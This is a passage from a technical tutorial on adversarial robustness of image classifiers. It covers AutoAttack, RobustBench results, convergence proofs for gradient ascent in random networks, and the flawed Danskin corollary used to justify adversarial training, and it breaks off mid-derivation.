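One of the broken defences had used adversarial training. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and the defence trained the network against a multi-step gradient attack adapted to this code. The network kept 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 30% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with better gradients. Adversarial training without the encoding does much better than 30% at the same budget. The search used in training had been too weak, so the network had learned to resist only weak perturbations. The original results contained a warning sign, because perturbations computed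 on another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack had.

The new attacks fooled the PGD-trained network on many images but didn't disprove the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. This is probably partly because PGD training changes only the weights, so it adds no rounding, randomness or clean-up step that could mask gradients. Changing only the weights doesn't guarantee useful gradients, however, since training against single-step adversaries can mask them too.

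### AutoAttack

Many evaluations after 2018 were still too weak, often because the researchers had chosen poor settings for PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

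- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and sets its own step size
- targeted APGD-DLR, the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the closest point where the prediction changes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and so doesn't depend on gradients

PGD with a fixed step size tends to stop improving early, because large steps overshoot the maximum and small ones don't explore much of the box. APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If the loss hasn't risen often enough, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein found that, on four adversarially trained networks, APGD reached a higher loss than 1,000 iterations of PGD at any of seven fixed step sizes.

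The choice of loss matters because an input can have a high cross-entropy and still be classified correctly. Suppose there are ten classes, and one perturbation lowers the correct class's probability to 0.30 while spreading the rest evenly over the other nine. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of 1.20. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.45 and raises one wrong class to 0.50, which makes the prediction wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. Maximising cross-entropy would therefore select the first perturbation over the second, although only the second causes a misclassification.

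Cross-entropy also stops giving a usable gradient when the network is extremely confident, as with the linear classifier whose weights we multiplied by 1,000. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this by dividing one gap between class scores by another. With $z_y$ for the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

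$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the DLR unchanged, while the cross-entropy falls from about 0.14 to a number the computer rounds to zero. The DLR is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

Croce and Hein tested both changes, the adaptive step size and the DLR loss, on 43 models trained for robustness in the maximum norm. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching to the DLR loss lowered these figures to 50.47% and 48.53%. On average, changing the loss therefore reduced accuracy more than changing the step size did, although some of these models mask their gradients, which probably enlarges the difference.

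Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Image models on RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the newest published in 2024, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16, ranked first for CIFAR-10 in June 2026, and a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues ranked fifth.

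*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) reports new attack results for the WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues. The network classified 93.26% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 70.65% under the paper's strongest combination of attacks at a budget of 8/255. The 70.65% isn't an official leaderboard score, because Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran only versions of APGD. It is still far above the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the 2017 network, and much of the progress came from more training data and larger networks.

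Using cross-entropy alone would have overstated the model's robustness, since APGD-CE left 73.48% accuracy, 2.8 points more than the strongest combination. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found larger gaps on other datasets, shown here for smaller networks with the same design (WideResNet-28-10) and budget.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | Strongest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.44% | 70.28% | 67.25% |
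| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 95.56% | 68.27% | 63.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.58% | 44.06% | 38.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 65.19% | 37.43% | 31.28% |

The gap is widest on the datasets with the most classes. This fits the example above, because more classes give an attack more ways to raise cross-entropy without changing the prediction. But the gap also differs between the two ten-class datasets, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

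Most of the gap disappears if the search starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the DLR loss. On the WideResNet-70-16, a refined version of this attack reduced accuracy to 70.74% in about a seventh of the time that the targeted attack needed to reach 70.73%. With a better objective, gradient ascent could therefore find nearly all the perturbations that the targeted attack found.

### A good search and a robust model

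PGD can nearly solve the inner maximisation on a network that isn't robust at all, though discussions of adversarial training often merge the claim that PGD does this with the claim that the network is robust. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. PGD succeeded so often because the network had adversarial examples near almost every image.

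Cascade adversarial training, another defence in the 2018 study, is a less extreme example. It trained a network partly on adversarial examples made in advance for a different network. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking, and the defence's inventors had tested it properly. But its accuracy was only about 15% at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

High accuracy under PGD supports a claim of robustness only if PGD rarely misses an adversarial example that exists for that network. Checking this requires an exact solver or attacks that could succeed where PGD fails. The large CIFAR-10 models have been checked only with attacks, most of which also follow gradients and might miss the same examples. Nobody therefore knows how far the true robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 is below 70.65%.

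Carlini and colleagues used a solver to measure the robustness of a tiny MNIST network, so they didn't have to trust that an attack had found the nearest adversarial example. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both the normal and the PGD-trained version, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo that gain, but in seven of the 35 cases the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training.

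## Proofs that gradient ascent succeeds at the start of training

Solvers and attacks test one trained network at a time. A proof can cover a whole class of networks and every point within the budget, but only if the weights have a simple description. Trained weights don't, but weights at the start of training are independent random numbers, and sums of many such numbers are predictable. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) used this predictability to prove that gradient ascent finds a local maximum of the loss at the start of adversarial training. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that a first-order adversary converges.

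### The network and the theorem

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. It takes an input of $d$ numbers and returns a single number:

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \, \sigma(w_r \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The function $\sigma$ is softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The vector $w_r$ holds the weights leading into unit $r$, and each of its entries comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The unit's weight in the output, $a_r$, is $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ with equal probability. Practitioners commonly initialise networks at about this scale, which keeps the signals in each layer at a similar size.

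The budget is Euclidean, so the allowed perturbations form a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and its surface is a sphere. The loss is the squared error $L(\delta) = (y - f(x+\delta))^2$. Deng and colleagues assume that the error $|y - f|$ stays between two positive constants everywhere in the ball. The search starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \eta \nabla L(\delta_t)\right)$$

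where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls any point outside the ball back to the nearest point on the sphere. Unlike the PGD of the earlier sections, this version uses the gradient itself and not its signs. (The paper minimises the negative of the loss, so its minima are maxima here.)

The theorem has three conditions:

- the width $m$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$
- the budget $\epsilon$ is below a threshold of order $1/(\log m)^2$
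- the step size $\eta$ is below $\epsilon^2$ and below another threshold of order $1/(\log m)^2$

Then, with high probability, the search needs at most order $\eta^{-2}$ steps to reach a point on the sphere within order $\eta^{1/2}$ of a local maximum. Halving the step size therefore quadruples the bound on the number of steps and divides the bound on the distance by about 1.4. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate once the search is close, the distance goes to zero.

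These conditions are far from practice. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and $784^{5/2}$ gives a width of about 17 million hidden units. At that width, $1/(\log m)^2$ is about 0.0036. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4, more than 2,000 times as far. This comparison is rough because the theorem doesn't specify its constants, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

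The bound on the number of steps is loose too. At the largest step size the theorem could allow, $\eta = \epsilon^2$, the guaranteed distance $\eta^{1/2}$ is as large as the ball's radius, so the guarantee hardly narrows down where the search ends. If we ignore the constants, reducing that distance to a tenth of the radius requires $\eta = \epsilon^2/100$. The bound is then $10{,}000/\epsilon^4$ steps, or 100 million for a budget of 0.1. One lemma in the appendix assumes an even smaller step size, well below $\epsilon^4$. Deng and colleagues suggest that their theory partly explains why PGD needs so few iterations, but a bound this large can't explain why seven or 20 are enough.

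### The path through the ball

The proof first shows that the search can't stall inside the ball. The gradient of the loss is $2(f-y)\nabla f$, which is zero only if $f - y$ or $\nabla f$ is zero. The assumption on the error ensures that $f - y$ is never zero, so by continuity it can't change sign. The search therefore always pushes the output in the same direction, away from the label.

The other factor is

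$$\nabla f(x + \delta) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \, \sigma'(w_r \cdot (x+\delta)) \, w_r$$

At any fixed point, the gradient is a sum of $m$ independent random vectors, so by the central limit theorem it behaves like a normally distributed vector with $d$ coordinates. For large $d$, the length of such a vector is very unlikely to be much smaller than usual, since most of its coordinates would have to be small at once. Deng and colleagues show that the gradient changes little across a small enough ball, so with high probability its length stays above a positive constant everywhere in the ball.

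They also show that the second derivatives of $f$ are at most of order $\log m$. A step inside the ball raises the loss by $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient, plus or minus a curvature correction proportional to $\eta^2$. If $\eta$ is small, the first term outweighs the correction, and each step raises the loss by at least order $\eta$. The error has an upper bound, so the loss can't rise forever and the path must reach the sphere.

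### The path along the sphere

On the sphere, the projection cancels the outward part of each step. This leaves nearly a step along the tangent part of the gradient, which runs along the surface, with an error of order $\eta^2/\epsilon$. The critical points on the sphere are the points where the tangent part is zero, meaning that the gradient is parallel to $\delta$ and points straight out of the ball or straight in.

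A critical point might be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. To rule this out, the proof uses the curvature of the sphere itself. Suppose the gradient has length $g$ and points straight out. Moving a short distance $s$ along the sphere also brings the point inward by about $s^2/(2\epsilon)$, which lowers the loss by $g s^2/(2\epsilon)$. If the loss has curvature $h$ in the direction of travel, that adds $h s^2/2$. The loss therefore falls whenever

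$$h < \frac{g}{\epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is at least a positive constant and $h$ is at most of order $\log m$, so a small enough $\epsilon$ satisfies the condition in every direction along the sphere. Every critical point with an outward gradient is then a local maximum. Where the gradient points inward, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that the point is a local minimum along the sphere.

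The path must also avoid these minima. If the ball is small enough, the gradients at any two points in it differ in direction by less than 45 degrees. A gradient step that reaches the sphere from inside makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the outward direction where it lands. The gradient at the landing point is therefore less than 135 degrees from the outward direction. Near a minimum that angle would be close to 180 degrees, so the path can't land there.

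While the tangent part has length at least $\eta^{1/2}$, each step along the sphere raises the loss by at least order $\eta \times (\eta^{1/2})^2 = \eta^2$. The loss is bounded, so this can last for at most order $\eta^{-2}$ steps. Once the tangent part is shorter than $\eta^{1/2}$, the point is within order $\eta^{1/2}$ of a maximum, and later steps keep it there.

### Why a small budget leaves one maximum

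Deng and colleagues show that if the budget is below a further threshold, the loss has only one local maximum in the ball, which rules out local maxima much lower than the highest loss. As the ball shrinks, the gradients in it all point in nearly the same direction. Every maximum lies where $\delta$ is parallel to the gradient, so all the maxima must lie in one small patch of the sphere. Within this patch, the loss curves downward along the surface in every direction, so there can't be a dip separating two maxima. The only maximum is therefore the worst perturbation in the ball, and the search finds it with high probability.

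A small example, which isn't from the paper, shows the threshold. Let the input have two coordinates and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = \delta_1 + \frac{h}{2} \delta_2^2, \qquad h = 5$$

At the clean input, the gradient has length 1 and points along the first axis. On the circle of radius $\epsilon$ around that input, the point in the gradient direction is a maximum if $h < 1/\epsilon$, which here means $\epsilon < 0.2$. For larger $\epsilon$, it is a local minimum between two maxima.

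| Budget | Maxima | Angle from the gradient | Highest loss | Loss straight along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0° | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 60° either side | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 78° either side | 2.6 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 0.4, one maximum is at (0.2, 0.346). The gradient there is (1, 1.73), which is parallel to the perturbation, as it must be at a critical point. The two maxima have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which one the search reaches. But ascent from the clean input moves straight along the first axis and stops at a loss of 0.4, while ascent from a point slightly to one side reaches 0.5.

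Adding a third coordinate that doesn't affect the loss turns the stopping point into a saddle. Moving along the sphere from that point raises the loss in the direction of the second coordinate, where the curvature of 5 exceeds $1/\epsilon = 2.5$, and lowers it in the direction of the third, where the curvature is zero. The theorem's small budget excludes such points.

If the loss has only one maximum in the ball, every restart ends at the same point and therefore at the same loss. This can't explain the narrow clusters of losses that Mądry and colleagues measured, because their runs ended at points far apart. With a budget this small, the loss is also nearly linear across the ball, so repeated steps are almost unnecessary.

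### When the error approaches zero

The assumption that the error stays away from zero matters because squared error rises on both sides of the label. In another made-up example, $f$ is linear with two input coordinates and a gradient of length 1, and its output at the clean input is 0.1 above the label. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise the error to 0.4, for a loss of 0.16, or lower it through zero to −0.2, for a loss of 0.04. Both are local maxima of the loss, and gradient ascent ends at the smaller one from every start where the error is already negative, which is about 29% of the disc of allowed inputs.

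Deng and colleagues extend the theorem to other losses, provided that the size of the loss's slope with respect to $f$ stays between two positive bounds and its second derivative stays bounded. For two-class cross-entropy with a label $y$ of 0 or 1, the slope is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. This slope never changes sign, so cross-entropy doesn't produce a second maximum in the linear example. But the slope shrinks as the network learns, from a size of 0.5 when a new network assigns each class a probability of 0.5 to 0.001 when a trained network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. If $\nabla f$ and $\eta$ stay the same, a step inside the ball then increases the loss by about 250,000 times less.

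This slowdown affects searches that use the raw gradient. The sign steps in ordinary PGD cover the same distance however small the gradient is, unless the computer rounds it to zero.

### The scale of the inputs

In image experiments, the budget is usually a fixed fraction of the size of the input, so dividing every pixel value by ten also divides the budget by ten. Deng and colleagues' theory implies that this makes the inner maximisation easier at the start of training, because the random weights don't depend on the inputs. The smaller budget makes all the conditions in the proof easier to meet, even if it is large relative to the input.

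They first tested this on simulated inputs with two coordinates and a network of 16 hidden units. For each setting, they computed the loss at 10,000 random points in the ball. They then started PGD from the point with the lowest loss and used the best of ten step sizes. With an input scale of 0.01, the loss had a single maximum and PGD left its bad starting point within a few steps, even when the budget was ten times the input scale. At larger scales, the loss had many maxima and PGD took many steps to leave the starting point, unless they reduced the budget relative to the input. Wider networks generally had smoother loss surfaces.

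The second test used MNIST and a convolutional network that told odd digits from even ones. The search took 1,000 steps to find a point of low loss, then 1,000 steps of ascent from there. With an input scale of 0.1, it escaped that point easily even with a budget ten times the size of the input. At an intermediate scale, it escaped more easily with smaller budgets. At the largest scale, escape was difficult even with a budget of a thousandth of the input.

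These starting points are worse than the random ones in ordinary adversarial training. A budget ten times the size of the input is unrealistic, since it lets the attacker replace the image entirely. The MNIST runs also used a step size of 1.0 throughout, so each step covered a larger fraction of a smaller ball. This may explain some of the faster escape at small budgets.

Deng and colleagues then trained the MNIST network adversarially on 100 odd and 100 even digits and repeated the test during training. With the input scale at 0.1, escape was still easy after a few passes through the data but much harder after many, and the effect was stronger at larger input scales. They expected the search to slow down because the slope of the loss approaches zero as the network fits its labels. They also noted that the weights become less like random draws, and that the weights and perturbations might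 begin to cycle, each changing in response to the other. The theorem's main condition, random weights, therefore becomes less accurate as the search gets harder.

The benefit of small inputs also depends on the hidden units' activation function. Softplus is nearly linear close to zero, so shrinking the inputs while keeping the weights fixed makes the whole network more nearly linear, which is part of why the search gets easier. By contrast, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Shrinking the input and the budget together therefore leaves the shape of $f$ unchanged, although its size relative to the label still changes. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give an extreme case where each unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If the network's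 inputs are small enough, every unit outputs zero and no small perturbation changes the network's output.

### One gradient step in a random network

Other proofs about random networks concern whether an attacker can change the prediction, not whether the search reaches a maximum. An older line of argument, which Montanari and Wu summarise, uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to show that most inputs lie close to a decision boundary. This explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why gradient methods find them so easily.

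*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step is enough to find an adversarial example in almost the same network that Deng and colleagues studied. It takes the sign of $f$ as the prediction and scales the input to length $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the sign flips after a step of constant length, taken along the gradient if $f$ is negative and against it if $f$ is positive.

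In the proof, the output $f(x)$ and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the curvature of $f$ is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. Suppose $f(x)$ is 1 and the gradient has length 1. A step of length 2 against the gradient would take a linear function to −1. Over that distance, the network's gradient changes by about $2/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3{,}072$). The network is therefore almost linear along the step, and its output also ends near −1. The input has length about 55, so the perturbation is less than 4% of that length.

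A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, so Bubeck and colleagues bound how many units switch on or off. For a perturbation of length 1 and an input with 3,072 dimensions, a given unit has at most about a 7% chance of switching. The gradient therefore changes little, though showing this for all directions at once takes more work. In the ReLU case they could also replace the gradient with the direction $\sum_r a_r w_r$, which doesn't depend on the input, so a single direction can fool the network on many inputs.

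The smaller curvature bound suggests that the tiny budget in the theorem by Deng and colleagues comes partly from their method of proof. In the condition $h < g/\epsilon$, a curvature of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ would allow budgets of almost order $\sqrt{d}$, whereas a curvature of order $\log m$ allows only small ones. But the assumption about the error would fail at much smaller budgets than $\sqrt{d}$. If the output changes by about 1 for each unit of distance, a perturbation of constant length can make it equal to the label, which reduces the squared error to zero.

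Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 inputs on each of 100 random initialisations. They looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and hidden units, they found one every time. They also did so for deeper networks, but these needed more input dimensions and wider layers.

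*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved the result for any fixed number of ReLU layers. The perturbation again has a relative size of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The proof tracks the change in the gradient through the network one layer at a time. The narrowest layer so far is central because it limits how many dimensions the image of the ball can fill.

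The proof requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network comes close to meeting this condition, though experiments by Bubeck and colleagues found the same effect at ordinary sizes. The result also needs some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute almost the same output for every input, so an attacker can barely change the output.

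These proofs also limited how wide the network could be, which left open whether extremely wide networks might resist the attack. Montanari and Wu removed the limit and allowed almost any activation function. Their proof required the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball.

The proof is difficult because the direction of the gradient step depends on the same random weights as the network. The proof therefore splits each weight vector $w_r$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it. The unit's activation at $x$ depends only on the first part, so the second part is still random and independent of the activation. The gradient's component perpendicular to $x$ then has length of order 1 and its component along $x$ only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input. The proof uses the same split to calculate the network's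 output after the step.

### From random weights to trained ones

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for their explanation to apply. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) partly answered this in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They studied lazy training, a theoretical model of very wide networks in which each weight moves only slightly from its random starting value. Theorists use this model because they can prove that such networks learn efficiently and perform well on new data. Wang and colleagues proved that these networks are still vulnerable to a single gradient step.

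Montanari and Wu describe a result by Vardi and colleagues that doesn't rely on the weights staying near their starting values. It shows that two-layer ReLU networks aren't robust once they have been trained to classify every training example correctly. But it applies only if there are at most $\sqrt{d}$ training examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the limit is 55 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

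For one-hidden-layer networks, *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* avoids the search by replacing adversarial training with a convex problem. This problem gives an upper bound on the original one if the network is wide enough, and solving it also yields the worst-case inputs for the resulting network. The guarantee applies to trained weights, but they come from a different training method, so it doesn't explain why PGD works in ordinary adversarial training.

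The results on single gradient steps all concern networks that are easy to fool. The nearly linear behaviour that helps gradient ascent find adversarial examples also puts those examples close to the input, and adversarial training is supposed to move them away. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining why training against several steps gives better robustness than training against one is an open theoretical challenge. A proof about random weights can't explain this difference, because the difference appears only after adversarial training has changed the weights.

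## Proofs about the weight update

Once the search has found a perturbation with a high loss, adversarial training computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction. A small enough step lowers the loss at that perturbation, provided the gradient isn't zero. But the robust loss is the highest loss anywhere in the box, and a different perturbation may have the highest loss under the new weights. So the robust loss could rise even if the search had found the exact maximum. The standard proof that it falls contained an error for several years.

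### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, the robust loss is a function of the weights alone:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Its directional derivative $\phi'(\theta; h)$ is the rate at which it changes as the weights start to move in the direction $h$. A theorem that Danskin published in 1966, and which appears in textbooks such as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), gives this rate:

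$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the highest loss. The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, which the box is, and the weight gradient to vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation.

As the weights move, the loss at each tied perturbation changes at its own rate, and the one that rises fastest or falls slowest becomes the new maximum. Perturbations with clearly lower losses stay below the maximum over a very short distance, so they don't affect the rate in the formula.

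If there is only one maximiser, the "max" disappears from the formula and the robust loss is differentiable. Its gradient is the ordinary weight gradient at the worst perturbation, so training doesn't need to calculate how that perturbation shifts when the weights change. A step against this gradient lowers the robust loss at a rate equal to the gradient's squared length. The small budgets in the theorem by Deng and colleagues guarantee a single maximiser, but ordinary budgets don't.

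Ties are also harmless if all the tied perturbations have the same weight gradient, as *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) notes in its version of the theorem. For example, two tied perturbations might differ in a single pixel that feeds only into ReLUs that stay off, so the difference affects neither the loss nor its weight gradient.

### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify their weight update. A corollary in their appendix, which does not exclude ties between maximisers, states that if $\bar\delta$ is any maximiser and the weight gradient at $\bar\delta$ is not zero, a step against that gradient lowers the robust loss.

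Their proof sets $h = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \bar\delta, y)$. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximisers, the theorem gives

$$\phi'(\theta; h) \ge h \cdot h = \|h\|^2 > 0$$

This inequality is correct, but it only shows that the robust loss rises when the weights move along $h$. The corollary is true only if the robust loss falls when they move along $-h$. For a differentiable function the two statements are equivalent, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink where they tie, and at a kink the maximum may rise in both directions.

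*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, uses a very simple one in his lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives zero loss and is therefore a maximiser. The weight gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so the corollary implies that lowering $\theta$ will lower the robust loss. But $|\theta|$ is already at its minimum. Cevher points out that the directional derivative is one-sided, so the rate along $h$ doesn't determine the rate along $-h$.

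Applying the theorem to $-h$ gives the correct condition. The robust loss falls along $-h$ only if $h$ has a positive dot product with the weight gradient of every tied maximiser.

The corollary can also fail when a different step would lower the robust loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of size $t$ against A's gradient changes the weights by $(-2t, -t)$. This lowers A's loss by $5t$ but raises B's by $t$, so the robust loss rises by $t$. A step against B's gradient lowers B's loss by $2t$ but raises A's by $t$, so the robust loss also rises by $t$. A step of size $t$ along (0, −1) lowers both losses, and therefore the robust loss, by $t$.

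If both losses are linear in the weights, these changes are exact for every $t$, so a smaller learning rate doesn't help. Latorre and colleagues make the same point about their own counterexample.

The mistake is easy to miss. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) repeats the corollary and explicitly equates descent along the negative gradient with a positive derivative along the gradient.

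### Danskin's Descent Direction

The steepest direction that lowers every tied loss is opposite to the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, weighting A's gradient by $\lambda$ and B's by $1 - \lambda$ gives $(3\lambda - 1, 1)$. This is shortest at $\lambda = 1/3$, where it equals (0, 1), so the steepest descent direction is (0, −1). If some weighted average is zero, as with the gradients 1 and −1 of $\theta\delta$ at $\theta = 0$, no direction lowers the robust loss at a positive rate.

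Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes many maximisers and uses them to find a descent direction. Using ten maximisers, each from its own seven-step PGD run, would take about 80 forward and backward passes, compared with eight for ordinary PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues trained networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread across the batch. DDi raised the robustness of these networks faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are much more common in practice, PGD still did better. They acknowledge that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

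The example with A and B suggests one reason it may not matter. Suppose both losses start at 1, $t = 0.1$, and each update uses only the perturbation that is currently worst. The first update uses A and the next two use B.

| Updates | A's loss | B's loss | Robust loss | Robust loss with steps along (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
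| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After three updates, the weights are exactly where three steps along (0, −1) would have taken them. The first update raised the robust loss, but the next two made up for the increase because the three together used A and B in the same one-to-two ratio as the shortest average.

Random starts may help in a similar way. If PGD is equally likely to find A or B, the average of their gradients is (0.5, 1), and a step against this average lowers both losses. But real losses aren't linear in the weights, and a real network may have far more than two tied perturbations, so the errors might not cancel as well.

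### Near ties and approximate maximisers

At randomly chosen weights, an exact tie between two separate maxima would be a coincidence. Mądry and colleagues use similar reasoning to dismiss a related problem, that ReLU networks lack the continuous weight gradient the theorem assumes. They argue that training will never encounter the points where the gradient is discontinuous, because those points have measure zero.

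This argument is less convincing for ties, because training pushes the weights towards them. Lowering the highest loss tends to bring it down to the level of the next highest, as in the table. The same happens with the linear classifier from the first section, whose robust loss contains the term $\epsilon|w_i|$ for each coordinate. This term has a kink at $w_i = 0$, where every value of $\delta_i$ in the budget gives the same loss. If a pixel carries no information about the label, training moves its weight towards zero.

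Near ties can also make the robust loss rise, because a weight update has a finite size. Suppose B's loss starts below A's by a small gap $c$. A step against A's gradient still raises B's loss by $t$, so the robust loss rises whenever $t$ is larger than $c$. A unique maximiser guarantees descent only for sufficiently small steps, and a narrow gap can mean they must be very small.

Separate perturbations normally seem to reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues found this in their restart experiments, and Cevher reports the same pattern in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. But neither set of measurements shows how much the weight gradients differ between those perturbations, which determines whether the near ties in loss do any harm.

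Two perturbations can have similar losses but very different weight gradients. With the loss $\theta\delta$ and $\theta = 0.01$, the perturbations $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ have losses of 0.01 and −0.01. If an attack returned $\delta = -1$, the loss would be only 0.02 below the maximum, but the weight gradient would have the opposite sign from the gradient at $\delta = 1$, so the update would increase the robust loss. The evidence that PGD usually comes close to the maximum loss therefore doesn't establish that its weight updates are correct.

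Mądry and colleagues recognised that PGD finds local maxima and offered a partial answer. They apply the theorem only to a region of the box in which the local maximum is the highest point. If no other point in the region ties with it, the update lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that region. This is progress against the perturbation that PGD found, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the box.

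Liang, Liang and colleagues warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that the weight update can be misleading if the search stops well below the maximum. This is a risk because practitioners usually stop the search early. They ran AutoAttack's version of PGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images. The number of iterations needed to reach the best loss varied widely between images, and the standard limit was mostly too low. However, late improvements can be tiny, so this doesn't show that the earlier perturbations gave bad updates.

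*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers. The proof uses sets of these maximisers, so it doesn't justify relying on the single perturbation that a PGD run returns.

In practice, the loss on PGD's perturbations fell steadily while Mądry and colleagues trained their networks. On CIFAR-10 it also dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate. The weights jumping back and forth across kinks before each reduction could explain these drops, but so could noise from random batches, which smaller steps also reduce. Ordinary training often shows similar drops for that second reason. The training curves include only the losses that PGD found, so we can't tell from them whether the true robust loss fell too.

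### Cycling

The loss $\theta\delta$ shows how weights and perturbations can cycle, as Deng and colleagues suspected they might. Suppose that both sides take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, with no limit on $\delta$ for now:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta\,\theta_t$$

Squaring and adding the two equations gives

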